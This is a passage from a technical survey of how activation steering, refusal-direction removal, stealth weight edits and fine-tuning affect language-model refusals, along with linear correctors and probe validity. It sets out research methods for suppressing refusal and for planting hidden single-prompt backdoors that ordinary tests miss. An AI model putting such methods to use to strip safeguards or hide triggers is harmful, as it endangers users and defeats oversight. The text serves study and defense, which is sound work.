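Shrinking every feature by the same factor can still change the model's output, because neural networks use thresholds as well as comparisons between features. It also affects attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, because attention scores depend on products of hidden states. When every token is steered, the part of a score that comes from the original states shrinks to 0.8², or 0.64, of its previous size. The model then spreads its attention more evenly across tokens, which could weaken its response to the few words that make a request harmful.

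The layers after the steered one are nonlinear. A random vector has small components along thousands of directions, and those layers may respond to a combination of them even if no single component is large. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering had much less effect in late layers than in middle ones, where more of the network remains to amplify the change. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the model may have largely decided whether to refuse before it reaches the late layers.

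Some refusals are closer to failing than others. In the first version of the tests on Llama3-8B, the model complied with 6 percent of requests for dangerous expert advice and 27 percent of requests about malware and hacking. A perturbation that has almost no effect on average can still turn a refusal into compliance when the request was already close to the boundary, just as random noise can change the label a classifier gives to some photographs.

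Such failures were easy to see because the experiment was large. Testing each of 1,000 vectors on 100 requests produced 100,000 responses, so a failure that occurred once in 1,000 responses would have appeared about 100 times. A developer who tried one vector on the 100 requests would have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. The average-case argument for random vectors is partly right, since the model refused in more than 95 percent of cases, but it fails as a guarantee because a service that allows steering may handle millions of requests.

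### Plateaus around real hidden states

Earlier experiments seemed to support the reassuring view. In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim rotated hidden states of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They began to change much sooner when he started from an artificial random state instead of a real one. Researchers call the region around a real state where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

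This plateau and the test results on Llama3.1-8B can both be right, even though the 37-degree rotation in those tests would be just inside the plateau. Heimersheim changed only the last token of a ten-token text, whereas Korznikov and colleagues added the same vector to the whole prompt and every token of the response. A small change in the first few words of a response can also grow, because the model bases each new word on the ones it has already written. And a few percent of refusals could fail even if typical behavior shows a plateau.

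*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same effect on a larger scale. As the hidden state moves from one prompt's to another's, the output usually stays almost constant, changes sharply at one border, and then stays almost constant again. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the borders sharpen with more training or larger models. Hundreds or thousands of units switch on or off during this move without much effect on the output. A bound that counts every fold in the network, like Kůrková's for ReLU networks, would therefore greatly overestimate how often the output changes.

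*Activation plateaus* (2025) also reports a flat stretch followed by a sudden change, and notes that this matters for steering. A steering vector's effect need not grow in proportion to its length. A developer may see no effect at half strength and a completely different response at full strength, so testing a weak version of a vector does not show that a stronger one is safe.

Hidden states that the model would never produce by itself may lack plateaus, the surrounding regions in which small perturbations barely change the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial states assembled from a sparse autoencoder's vectors have no plateaus like those around real states. A steered state is also artificial, so further perturbations might affect it more than they would affect a real one.

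### Are feature directions more sensitive?

If models actively remove interference, they should resist random perturbations more than perturbations along a feature. Heimersheim's first results seemed to show this. He used the difference between two real hidden states as a stand-in for a feature, and GPT-2 responded sooner to movement along that difference than to movement in a random direction. He became less confident in this result after Lee and Heimersheim introduced better random directions for comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. A commenter also pointed out that plateaus could arise without superposition, in any model that works correctly and represents concepts as directions.

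Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a more specific test. They measured how far a hidden state must rotate toward a feature before the state near the end of the network changes by a set amount. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of two features. To describe the results, they modeled the response to a perturbation u as a function of

Σ wᵢ·|uᵢ|^p,

where uᵢ is the component of u along feature i and wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. If p = 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive features has the same effect as either feature alone. If p is above 2, the mixture has less effect, so the features themselves are special.

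In six language models with up to about 9 billion weights, p averaged about 2.3 for features found by comparing pairs of prompts. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, it was 2.40. Vectors from a sparse autoencoder gave smaller values, still above 2, and random directions gave about 2. This supports the idea that some directions are special in these models, although the features tested are only candidates for the ones the models use.

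The size of p also indicates how much protection this gives against random vectors. Suppose a perturbation spreads equally over k equally sensitive, perpendicular features. It must be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a perturbation along one feature to have the same effect. With p = 2.3, a perturbation spread over two features needs to be only about 5 percent longer. If the formula also held for 4,096 features, a perturbation spread over all of them would need to be 1.7 times as long.

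The reassuring argument assumes that only the largest component matters. This corresponds to an infinite p and would make the factor 64, but the measured p is much closer to 2 than to infinity. Extending the formula from pairs of features to thousands is speculative, and the measurements are of changes in hidden states, not refusals. Still, the measurements suggest that a random vector's many small components can have a large combined effect.

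Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that the models' responses to different directions, measured by the change in output probabilities, differed by a factor of up to about 70. But at some angles, perturbing along the wealth or gender feature had more effect than a typical random perturbation in only about two thirds of prompts.

### How many directions control refusal

A chosen vector can point entirely in the direction that has the most effect. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that one direction was enough to control refusal in many models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the hidden state's component along it made them comply with harmful ones. Removing the component along a random direction would take away only about 1/4,096 of the squared length of a hidden state in Llama3.1-8B, so the effect depends on which direction is removed.

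Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether steering with more directions gives more control. They collected 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, subtracted the hidden states within each pair, and used three methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from the differences. They call a behavior one-dimensional if a single direction is enough to both cause and suppress it, and further directions add little.

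By this definition, safety refusals were one-dimensional in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. All three methods found an effective direction for the Qwen model, and two of them found one for Llama. These directions were distinct, so a behavior that is one-dimensional in this sense can have more than one effective direction.

The models can also refuse harmless requests if a developer instructs them to refuse everything. Removing the directions for safety refusals did little to stop this. Wang and colleagues then extracted new directions from pairs of refusing and helpful answers to harmless questions, but even five of these did not reliably control the refusals. In Llama, removing them had little effect, and in Qwen it also made the responses less coherent.

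The extraction methods may have missed a better set of directions, so the failure with five does not prove that general refusal needs more than five. A refusal that follows an explicit instruction may also depend on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which would be hard to remove without other damage. For safety testing, refusal has no single effective dimension, because the dimension depends on what triggers the refusal and on how the researchers look for directions.

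### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors

In 2024 a researcher found about 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors with almost the same effect, which was to make a language model answer in computer code. The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, and started with one vector that had this effect. The researcher then used gradient descent to find more vectors one at a time, each perpendicular to all the previous ones and optimized to produce hidden states eight layers later that were similar to those from the first vector.

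One proposed explanation was that all the vectors overlap slightly with a single "code" direction. Geometry limits the size of this overlap. A fixed direction's cosines with a set of mutually perpendicular vectors are its coordinates along them, so their squares add up to at most 1. If m such vectors all have a cosine of at least δ with that direction, then m is at most 1/δ². With 800 vectors, δ can be no more than about 0.035.

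A commenter showed that a similar limit applies to vectors that are only nearly perpendicular. If no two of them have a cosine above ε, the sharpest version of the limit is

m ≤ (1 − ε)/(δ² − ε),

provided that δ² is larger than ε. It follows from comparing the length of the vectors' sum with the sum's component along the fixed direction. For δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, there can be at most 12 vectors, however many dimensions the space has. The enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space is therefore no help if all of them must point noticeably toward the same feature.

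A cosine of 0.035 is not much more than the typical 0.022 for a random vector in 2,048 dimensions. The later vectors were also about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, so each could move the hidden state by 0.7 units along the shared direction. If that were enough to produce code, about one in 18 random vectors of the same length would produce it too, which would be easy to test.

Another result counts against the explanation. Averaging the first 20 vectors preserves their average component along any shared direction, but the model still refused when steered with the average. The average was much shorter than the individual vectors because their perpendicular parts partly cancel. When the researcher rescaled such averages to about the original length, the model wrote code again. Single vectors also stopped working when shortened to 7 units.

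The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on its total length as well as its component along one direction. Later layers may suppress short perturbations and turn many different long ones into similar states, which would explain this. A defense that monitors or removes a single direction could miss hundreds of other vectors with the same effect.

### Side effects of useful vectors

Developers normally choose steering vectors for a purpose, and those vectors can weaken refusal more than random ones do. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines vectors learned from harmless data to make a model more compliant or have it answer in JSON. These vectors substantially raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers. They made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the hidden states of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones.

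*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports tests on six models of 3 to 32 billion weights, drawn from three families. In one 14-billion-weight Qwen model, harmful requests succeeded 4 percent of the time without steering and 42 percent of the time with a steering vector for "self-awareness". Across the tests, the loss of safety correlated with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction.

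This can be true even though Korznikov and colleagues found near-zero overlap, because the vectors come from different sources. A vector computed from two sets of prompts can include a substantial part of the refusal direction if the model would refuse one set more often than the other. A developer could then measure and remove the overlap, but this would do little about the failures that Korznikov and colleagues observed, because their vectors barely overlapped with the refusal direction.

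Steering can also be unreliable at its intended task. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same vector had different effects on different prompts. A developer who deploys a steering vector therefore has to test, on realistic prompts, both whether it has the intended effect and whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The results apply only to that vector at that strength and layer.

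### Are wider models easier to steer?

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* that higher-dimensional hidden states make models more capable but also easier to steer into harmful behavior. In their view, a model represents abstract concepts such as safety as directions only when its hidden-state space is large enough, and an attacker can then use those directions.

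As part of their evidence, Teo and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that separate two groups of hidden states along one direction, to tell prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones. They tested the probes on emotions that were not in the training set. The probes were clearly more accurate on models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions than on smaller ones. In plots of the last layer, the two groups formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions but overlapped in the smaller models.

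Wider models usually also have more layers, more weights and more training, and these models came from different families. Any of these differences could improve how a model represents emotion. The probes also measured emotion rather than refusal, because the smaller models had no version trained for safety.

Teo and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Take N hidden states with D dimensions each and assign every state a random label of +1 or −1. A linear function with weights of length at most L can match these labels, on average, to a degree of at most about

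L√(D/N).

The formula comes from multiplying each state by its label and adding up the results. The best weights point along this sum, whose typical length is √(ND) if every coordinate has variance 1. Multiplying that length by L and dividing by N gives L√(D/N). Teo and colleagues conclude that reducing D should make it harder to find an effective steering vector.

An upper bound on how well a probe can fit random labels does not measure how vulnerable a model is to steering. A probe with enough dimensions can separate any small sample, even if the labels are meaningless. Rademacher complexity measures this ability to fit random labels, and the larger it is, the weaker the guarantee that a direction found on N examples will work on new ones. Taken alone, the bound implies that steering vectors would be harder to find in a wide model, because someone looking for one would need more examples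 to be sure it was real.

The formula's dependence on D also comes from the choice of units. If every coordinate has variance 1, the length of the hidden state grows as √D. If normalization instead gives every state the same length R, the same derivation yields LR/√N, which does not depend on D.

The experiments by Teo and colleagues include three models of similar size but different width, which allows a rough check of their hypothesis that wider models are easier to steer. When they steered by adding a vector based on the refusal direction, Llama2-7B-Chat (4,096 dimensions) still refused 3 percent of harmful requests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct (3,584) refused 11 percent, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT (3,072) refused 41 percent, which is the order the hypothesis predicts. But when they removed the direction instead, the models refused 7, 0 and 14 percent respectively, so the widest model was no longer the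 easiest to steer. Three models from three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of width.

### Compressing the hidden states

Teo and colleagues also built two defenses that reduce dimensions. One compresses the vectors that a single attention head in each layer uses to compare tokens, for example to 64 dimensions in Llama. The other, called the bottleneck, halves the dimensions of the whole hidden state after the first layer and then expands it. Both require further training, so for comparison they trained unmodified models on harmful requests paired with refusals.

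The table gives their results in percent. The middle columns show how often each model refused harmful requests during steering and harmless requests without steering. The last column shows the share of grade-school math problems each model solved.

| Model | Version | Harmful refused, steered | Harmless refused, not steered | Math solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Original | 3 | 0 | 24 |
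| Llama2-7B | Extra training only | 66 | 4 | 22 |
| Llama2-7B | Compressed attention | 94 | 28 | 2 |
| Llama2-7B | Bottleneck | 95 | 0 | 21 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Original | 41 | 0 | 51 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Extra training only | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Compressed attention | 90 | 25 | 15 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Bottleneck | 82 | 7 | 45 |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 11 | 1 | 82 |
| Qwen2-7B | Extra training only | 14 | 9 | 82 |
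| Qwen2-7B | Compressed attention | 89 | 12 | 28 |
| Qwen2-7B | Bottleneck | 23 | 3 | 28 |

The bottleneck protected Llama very well against steering, with little loss in math performance. It gave Qwen little protection and greatly reduced its math performance. Compressed attention protected all three models but severely reduced their ability to solve math problems.

Lower dimension is unlikely to be the main reason for the protection. Compressing one attention head leaves the hidden state with all its coordinates, so an attacker can still add any vector to it. The bottleneck halves the dimension at one point, but later layers can use the full space again. Halving the dimension D lowers the theoretical limit by a factor of only √2, whereas Llama's refusals of harmful requests during steering rose from 3 to 95 percent. The bottleneck's position also mattered. With the same 2,048 dimensions,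 Llama refused 95 percent of these requests if the bottleneck came after the first layer, but 45 percent if it came after the last.

A more likely explanation is that the extra training taught the modified models to represent harmful requests in a way that a single direction no longer captures. Probes for harmfulness became less accurate in the defended Llama and Gemma models, which fits this account. The defenses also did not protect against an attack that optimizes the prompt's text. That attack succeeded on 42 percent of requests to the original Llama model, 43 percent with the bottleneck and 53 percent with compressed attention.

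To isolate the effect of dimension, researchers would have to train models of different widths on the same data, with the same number of weights. They could then steer each model with vectors of the same length relative to its hidden states and compare how often the models stop refusing.

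## Correcting a model's errors with one linear unit

A linear unit computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates and responds if the sum passes a threshold, without changing the state as steering does. In a high-dimensional space, one such unit can often separate a single known error from millions of other inputs. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) proposes using this to correct a model without retraining it. The paper calculates that in 50 dimensions, one plane separates a random point from a billion others with a probability of about 99.6 percent.

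### One error among a million inputs

Suppose the features of each input (its hidden state, for example) form a point in the d-dimensional unit ball centered at the origin. Let x be the feature vector of an input on which the model is wrong, and y that of any other input. The plane through x perpendicular to the line from the origin to x separates x from y if x·y is less than x·x.

If the plane fails to do this, the angle at x between the directions to the origin and to y is at least 90 degrees. By Thales' theorem, x then lies in the ball whose diameter joins the origin to y. This ball has radius at most 1/2, so it fills at most 2⁻ᵈ of the unit ball's volume. If x is uniformly random in the unit ball, the plane therefore fails with probability at most 2⁻ᵈ, and the probability that it fails for at least one of N other inputs is at most N·2⁻ᵈ. With a million other inputs and d = 30, this bound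 is about 0.09 percent.

*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov et al., 2018) points out that only x has to be random. The other inputs can be clustered, or even chosen by an adversary who does not know x.

*Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) proves that every point in a sample can be linearly separable from all the others, even when the sample size grows exponentially with dimension. A million random points form about 10¹² ordered pairs. In d dimensions, separation fails for each pair with probability 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, so 49 dimensions keep the chance of any failure below 0.1 percent.

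A plane through x leaves no tolerance for small changes in x. We can add tolerance by moving the plane toward the origin, to a fraction α of the distance to x, but the ball of failures then has a radius of up to 1/(2α) and the bound becomes N/(2α)ᵈ. For α = 0.8 and a million other inputs, keeping the bound below 0.1 percent takes 45 dimensions, compared with 30 when the plane passes through x.

### Building the corrector

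A corrector has two parts, a linear unit that recognizes the error and a rule for what to do when it responds. The rule might substitute the right answer or send the case to a person. The original model stays as it is. Gorban and colleagues build the unit in four steps:

1. Subtract the average feature vector from all feature vectors.
2. Drop the directions in which the features hardly vary.
3. Rescale the remaining directions so that each has variance 1, which statisticians call whitening.
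4. Use the error's own feature vector as the unit's weights, and set the threshold at a fraction α of its squared length.

None of these steps requires iterative training, but the third can be difficult. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) notes that exact whitening may be unavailable for high-dimensional data.

Developers can add more correctors as they find more errors, but each one adds to the chance of a false response. If each corrector's plane passes through the error it corrects, the chance of any false response when correcting 1,000 random errors among a million inputs is at most 93 percent in 30 dimensions and 0.09 percent in 40. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) notes that correctors could also conflict if the model makes too many mistakes.

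### Conditions on the data

Real features do not fill a ball evenly, so Gorban and colleagues allow the probability density to exceed the uniform density by a factor of up to C/rᵈ, where C is a constant. The bound for a plane through x then becomes N·C/(2r)ᵈ, which decreases as the dimension d grows only if r is above 1/2.

A simple example shows why this limit is necessary. If all the data fill the ball whose diameter joins the origin to y, their density is 2ᵈ times the uniform density, and the plane through any data point x fails to separate x from y. Subtracting the average from the data would fix this example, but it would not help with data that form several tight clusters.

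A broader condition, called smeared absolute continuity, requires that any convex region with an exponentially small share of the ball's volume also have an exponentially small probability. Under this condition, Gorban and colleagues prove that some plane separates each point from the rest, even in samples whose size grows exponentially with d. However, the sample size in the theorem grows by at most 5 percent per dimension, so the theorem covers at most 131 points in 100 dimensions, and covering a million points takes at least 284 dimensions. The theorem explains which data become separable as the dimension grows, but it gives a practical guarantee only for very large d.

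### Thirteen thousand faces

Gorban and colleagues tested separability on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. FaceNet, a face recognition network, turned each photograph into 128 numbers. The researchers kept the 57 directions with the most variance, whitened the data and scaled every vector to length 1. The table gives the number of photographs that the linear unit could not separate.

| Threshold α | Not separable from all other photographs | Not separable from photographs of other people |
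|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,826 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 475 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |

If the vectors had pointed in random directions in 57 dimensions, far fewer than one failure would have been expected at α = 0.8. The actual failure rate per pair was 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, about what random directions in 16 dimensions would give. At that rate, the unit failed to separate each photograph from one other photograph on average. For pairs of different people, the effective dimension measured the same way was 27.

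The four failures at α = 0.99 came from two pairs of identical images with different labels. The test happened to uncover these labeling mistakes.

An effective dimension of 16 is too low for the simple guarantee. With a million other inputs, N·2⁻¹⁶ is about 15, which is above 1, so the bound is vacuous. Adding features does not necessarily help. In *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) define the intrinsic dimension n of a dataset by setting the failure rate for two random points equal to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, so that n = d for points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. When they replace the coordinates with polynomials in them, raising the degree adds many features, but beyond some degree n falls and the data become harder to separate.

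### Does a corrector recognize similar errors?

Developers usually want a corrector to catch new errors of the same kind, but high dimension makes this harder. Sutton and colleagues prove that a unit built from k examples of a class, with its plane as tight as in the simplest theorem, recognizes a new member of the class with probability at most 1 − (1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾)ᵏ, where n is the intrinsic dimension of the class. For ten examples and n = 16, this bound is about one in 13,000. The unit is selective because it responds to almost no inputs, so it also misses nearly all the new errors that the developer wants it to catch.

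Lowering the threshold helps if similar errors have similar features. Suppose the feature vectors of two errors of the same kind typically have a cosine of 0.5, and the unit responds to any input whose cosine with a known error exceeds 0.3. The unit will then catch most similar errors. The probability that an unrelated input with random features would trigger it is below one in 10¹⁵ in 768 dimensions, but 12 percent in 16.

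High dimension allows a looser threshold, but it does not make similar errors cluster. The faces clustered because FaceNet's training puts photographs of the same person close together. At α = 0.8, nearly all the failures involved only photographs of the same person, which is the kind of generalization a corrector needs. An ordinary model is not trained to place its similar errors close together, so developers have to test a corrector on new errors.

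The separation theorems also do not protect against attackers. An attacker who can shift the features of a corrected error by slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of their length can push them back across the plane. In their work on random noise and attacks, Sutton and colleagues use a simplified form of smeared absolute continuity to prove that accurate classifiers can be vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations.

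### A guarantee that does not need high dimension

Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, avoid assumptions about dimension by counting known errors. Their corrector reduces the features of each input to a single score, and rejects the model's answer if the score is below a threshold. For each label, they set the threshold so that a share Δ of M known errors falls below it. A new error with that label is then rejected with probability at least

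(Δ − ε)·(1 − 2·exp(−2Mε²)),

for whichever ε between 0 and Δ makes this largest. With 288 known errors and Δ = 0.92, the guarantee is 81 percent. With 45 known errors and Δ = 0.78, it is 54 percent. The formula holds for any data distribution, provided that new inputs come from the same distribution and that the known errors played no part in choosing the score.

They tested the method on a network that sorts photographs of broken Roman pottery into five types. Their published figures imply that the network alone was right on about 42 percent of 887 test photographs. With the correctors, the system answered for only 157 photographs and was right on 108 of them, or 69 percent. The correctors rejected about 90 percent of the wrong answers but also about 70 percent of the right ones. This may suit an archaeologist who can examine the rejected pieces, but it is far from the ideal of correcting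 errors without affecting anything else.

For two of the five types, the correctors accepted more errors on the test photographs than the guarantee allows. In the worse case, they accepted 11 of 15 errors (73 percent), when the limit was 46 percent. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test errors, but chance alone would produce such a result only about 3 percent of the time. Another likely reason is that they had too little data and used the same photographs to choose the score and set the threshold, which breaks a condition of the theorem.

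### Changing the answer to one prompt

In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) apply single-input correction to language models. They added 10,000 corrections at once to each of three models, and at least 99.8 percent of the corrected prompts then produced the intended answer. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the other prompts from the same dataset triggered a correction, and none of the test passages from Wikipedia did. Each edit is designed for one exact prompt, and they did not test whether a reworded question would also get the corrected answer.

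The same selectivity creates a security problem. Someone with access to a model's weights can make it give a chosen response to one chosen prompt, while its behavior on ordinary tests stays almost the same. Sutton and colleagues prove that a random test prompt activates such an edit with probability at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2),

where n is again an intrinsic dimension based on how often two random prompts have features that a linear unit cannot separate, now with some tolerance. The factor of 1/2 in the exponent has a simple origin. If a random prompt activates the edit with probability p, two independent prompts both activate it with probability p². Both must then have features close to those of the chosen prompt, and therefore close to each other. This can happen no more often than two random prompts are inseparable, so p² is at most 2^(−(1 + n)).

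In one layer of the language model GPT-J, n was 16.7, so the chance of activation is at most 0.22 percent per prompt. The hidden states there have 4,096 dimensions, and if they pointed in random directions, n would be about 9,500 at the same tolerance. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than the number of dimensions suggests. But the measured activation rates were much lower than the guaranteed limit. When Sutton and colleagues tested 1,000 edits to GPT-J on 8,640 varied texts, no edit activated on any text.

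As with random noise on images, passing a test on N random prompts shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/N, so the test can miss a failure that occurs only on a prompt no tester would think of. Choosing test prompts more carefully may not help, because a similar bound covers any fixed test prompt when the attacker picks the trigger at random from a sufficiently varied set. Sutton and colleagues conclude that using a language model means trusting everyone who has had access to its weights. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy reveals any edit, however selective, but without such a copy, behavioral tests alone cannot rule one out.

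### What a successful probe proves

Linear probes, like those that Teo and colleagues trained on emotions, are also linear units. Researchers use them to test whether a model's hidden states contain certain information, such as whether a statement is true. In a high-dimensional space, finding a plane that separates true statements from false ones may prove very little.

A linear unit in d dimensions can perfectly fit any assignment of +1 and −1 labels to d + 1 points, provided the points do not all lie in one hyperplane. The unit has d weights and a threshold, so requiring its output to equal the label at every point gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, which always have a solution under this condition. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit any labeling of up to 4,097 such hidden states, even one chosen by coin toss.

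Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. If N points are in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them share a plane, the number of labelings that a plane can separate is

2·[ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ],

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. This is all 2ᴺ labelings up to N = d + 1, and exactly half of them at N = 2(d + 1). Beyond that the share collapses. In 4,096 dimensions, a plane can separate half of all labelings of 8,194 points but only about one in 10¹⁷ labelings of 9,000.

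A perfect fit to 400 hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property. It would be strong evidence if the researchers had first reduced the hidden states to 50 directions, chosen without looking at the labels, because a plane in 50 dimensions can fit almost none of the possible labelings of 400 points. Similarly, a linear unit can separate a model's known errors from its correct answers even if the model has no internal sign of being wrong.

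Testing the probe on examples held out from training can reveal whether it has merely fitted random labels, because such a probe will be right only about half the time on new examples. But a probe can pass this test by detecting something correlated with the label. If the true statements in a dataset are mostly about cities and the false ones mostly about animals, a probe that detects the topic will seem to detect truth.

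Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, help show whether a probe's score comes from memorizing individual words. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. They then train a second probe on these labels and test it on new sentences. If the second probe scores 90 percent and the original 95 percent, most of the original score could come from memorization. A large gap between the two scores is better evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech in a form that a linear unit can read. It does not show that the model uses this information, which researchers can test only by changing the hidden states and observing the output.

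## Random steps and volumes in the space of weights

Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and adding random noise to the weights both move a model to a different point in its weight space.

Suppose a model has d weights and its loss has gradient g. A step of length r along the gradient changes the loss by about r‖g‖. A random step of the same length typically has a component of only r/√d along the gradient, so it changes the loss by about r‖g‖/√d. For a model with 8 billion weights, √d is about 89,000, so a random step should have almost no effect compared with a training step of the same length.

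### Noise per weight

Instead of fixing the step's length, most experiments add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, which gives a step of length σ√d. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) points out that this √d cancels the 1/√d from the step's typical alignment with the gradient. The first-order change in the loss is therefore typically σ‖g‖, however many weights the model has. With σ = 0.005 and 8 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 450 but, to first order, typically changes the loss only as much as a step of length 0.005 along the gradient.

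Curvature adds a second term to the change in loss. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, this term is on average ½σ²·tr(H), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvature in all d directions. The term grows as σ², so it exceeds the first-order change once the noise is large enough. Near a well-trained model the curvature is mostly upward, so large enough noise raises the loss in almost every direction.

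The damage also varies little between draws if many directions contribute to it. When all the curvature is upward, the relative standard deviation of the damage is √(2/k), where k = tr(H)²/tr(H²) is the participation ratio of the curvature. For k = 10,000, this is 1.4 percent.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how well refusal survives random changes to a model's weights. They drew a random direction, rescaled its part in each layer to match the length of that layer's weights, and added as much as half of the rescaled direction to the weights. They then gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as compliance.

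Peng and colleagues tested four models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families, and all four kept refusing after small changes to their weights. Beyond some distance, refusal dropped almost as sharply as a step function, although the responses were still fluent. They call the region where refusal holds the safety basin, and found that it was wider in larger models.

Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples moved two of the models out of the basin, and adding safe examples to the training data kept them inside. Peng and colleagues conclude from this that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning stays within the basin. This is true almost by definition, because the basin is the region where the model refuses. To show the path of fine-tuning, they plotted the plane through the original model and two fine-tuned ones. The basin's width in random directions does not determine its width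 in that plane. *AsFT* (2025) states this limitation explicitly by defining the safety basin along two random directions.

Peng and colleagues also propose using the average refusal rate across random changes to the weights to predict fine-tuning risk. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna, and after the same harmful fine-tuning it complied one to four percentage points less often. Such small differences between only two models are weak evidence that the score predicts risk.

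### Most directions and the worst one

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with one found by optimization. Scores on general knowledge, math, coding and safety stayed nearly unchanged under random noise up to some size, then collapsed. Along the optimized direction, all of these scores had already collapsed at the smallest distance tested.

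Peng and colleagues had found a basin only for safety, while general knowledge declined gradually as the weights moved away from their original values. The scoring method may explain part of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues, who see basins when a benchmark grades generated answers as right or wrong, but smooth changes when it uses the probabilities the model assigns to answers.

For refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, they state with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. As with noise tests on images, testing 44 random directions without a failure is enough to support this claim in any number of dimensions, but the result gives no protection against a deliberately chosen direction.

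Chen and colleagues rescaled fine-tuning directions to the same length as the noise and found that their effects fell between the two extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like a random one. The direction from training on general instructions gave a narrower basin, and the one from training on harmful examples made refusal collapse quickly while other abilities survived.

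Chen and colleagues also prove a bound for the worst direction by smoothing the weights, as randomized smoothing does with inputs. By the formula of Cohen and colleagues, if copies of the model with noise of σ = 0.01 added to the weights refuse 99 percent of the time, the average refusal rate stays above one half for every weight change shorter than 0.023. But a fine-tuning step that changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 has a length of 0.84, about 36 times that limit. Covering that step would require σ = 0.36, far larger than a typical weight. As with randomized smoothing of inputs, the bound does not cover the original model without noise.

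### Why fine-tuning is not a random step

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the reassuring view as a theorem. If safety depends on k sensitive directions in a space of d weights, a random update has only about k/d of its squared length in those directions. For 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million.

Fine-tuning still often weakens safety, even when the data are harmless. Springer and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply because the training data determine the direction of the update and because the sensitive directions change as the weights move.

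They then show how damage can arise even if the gradient g starts out perpendicular to every sensitive direction. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg,

where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not. The movement along them then grows as t², and the damage, which is proportional to its square, grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

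Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable, but the theorem assumes that Hg points partly along the sensitive directions, and they did not test this assumption. They say the necessary curvature analysis takes too much computation, although subtracting the gradients at two nearby points approximates Hg. They instead measured how much the total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap was larger for most of the datasets that damaged safety. The overlap did not clearly predict damage for LoRA, a popular method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights.

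### Random changes that improve a model

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) shows that random steps can change a language model enough to improve its performance on a task. Gan and Isola added noise with σ = 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and measured how often a noisy copy beat the original on a task by a given margin. The share of copies that did so rose steadily with model size. Copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse on others.

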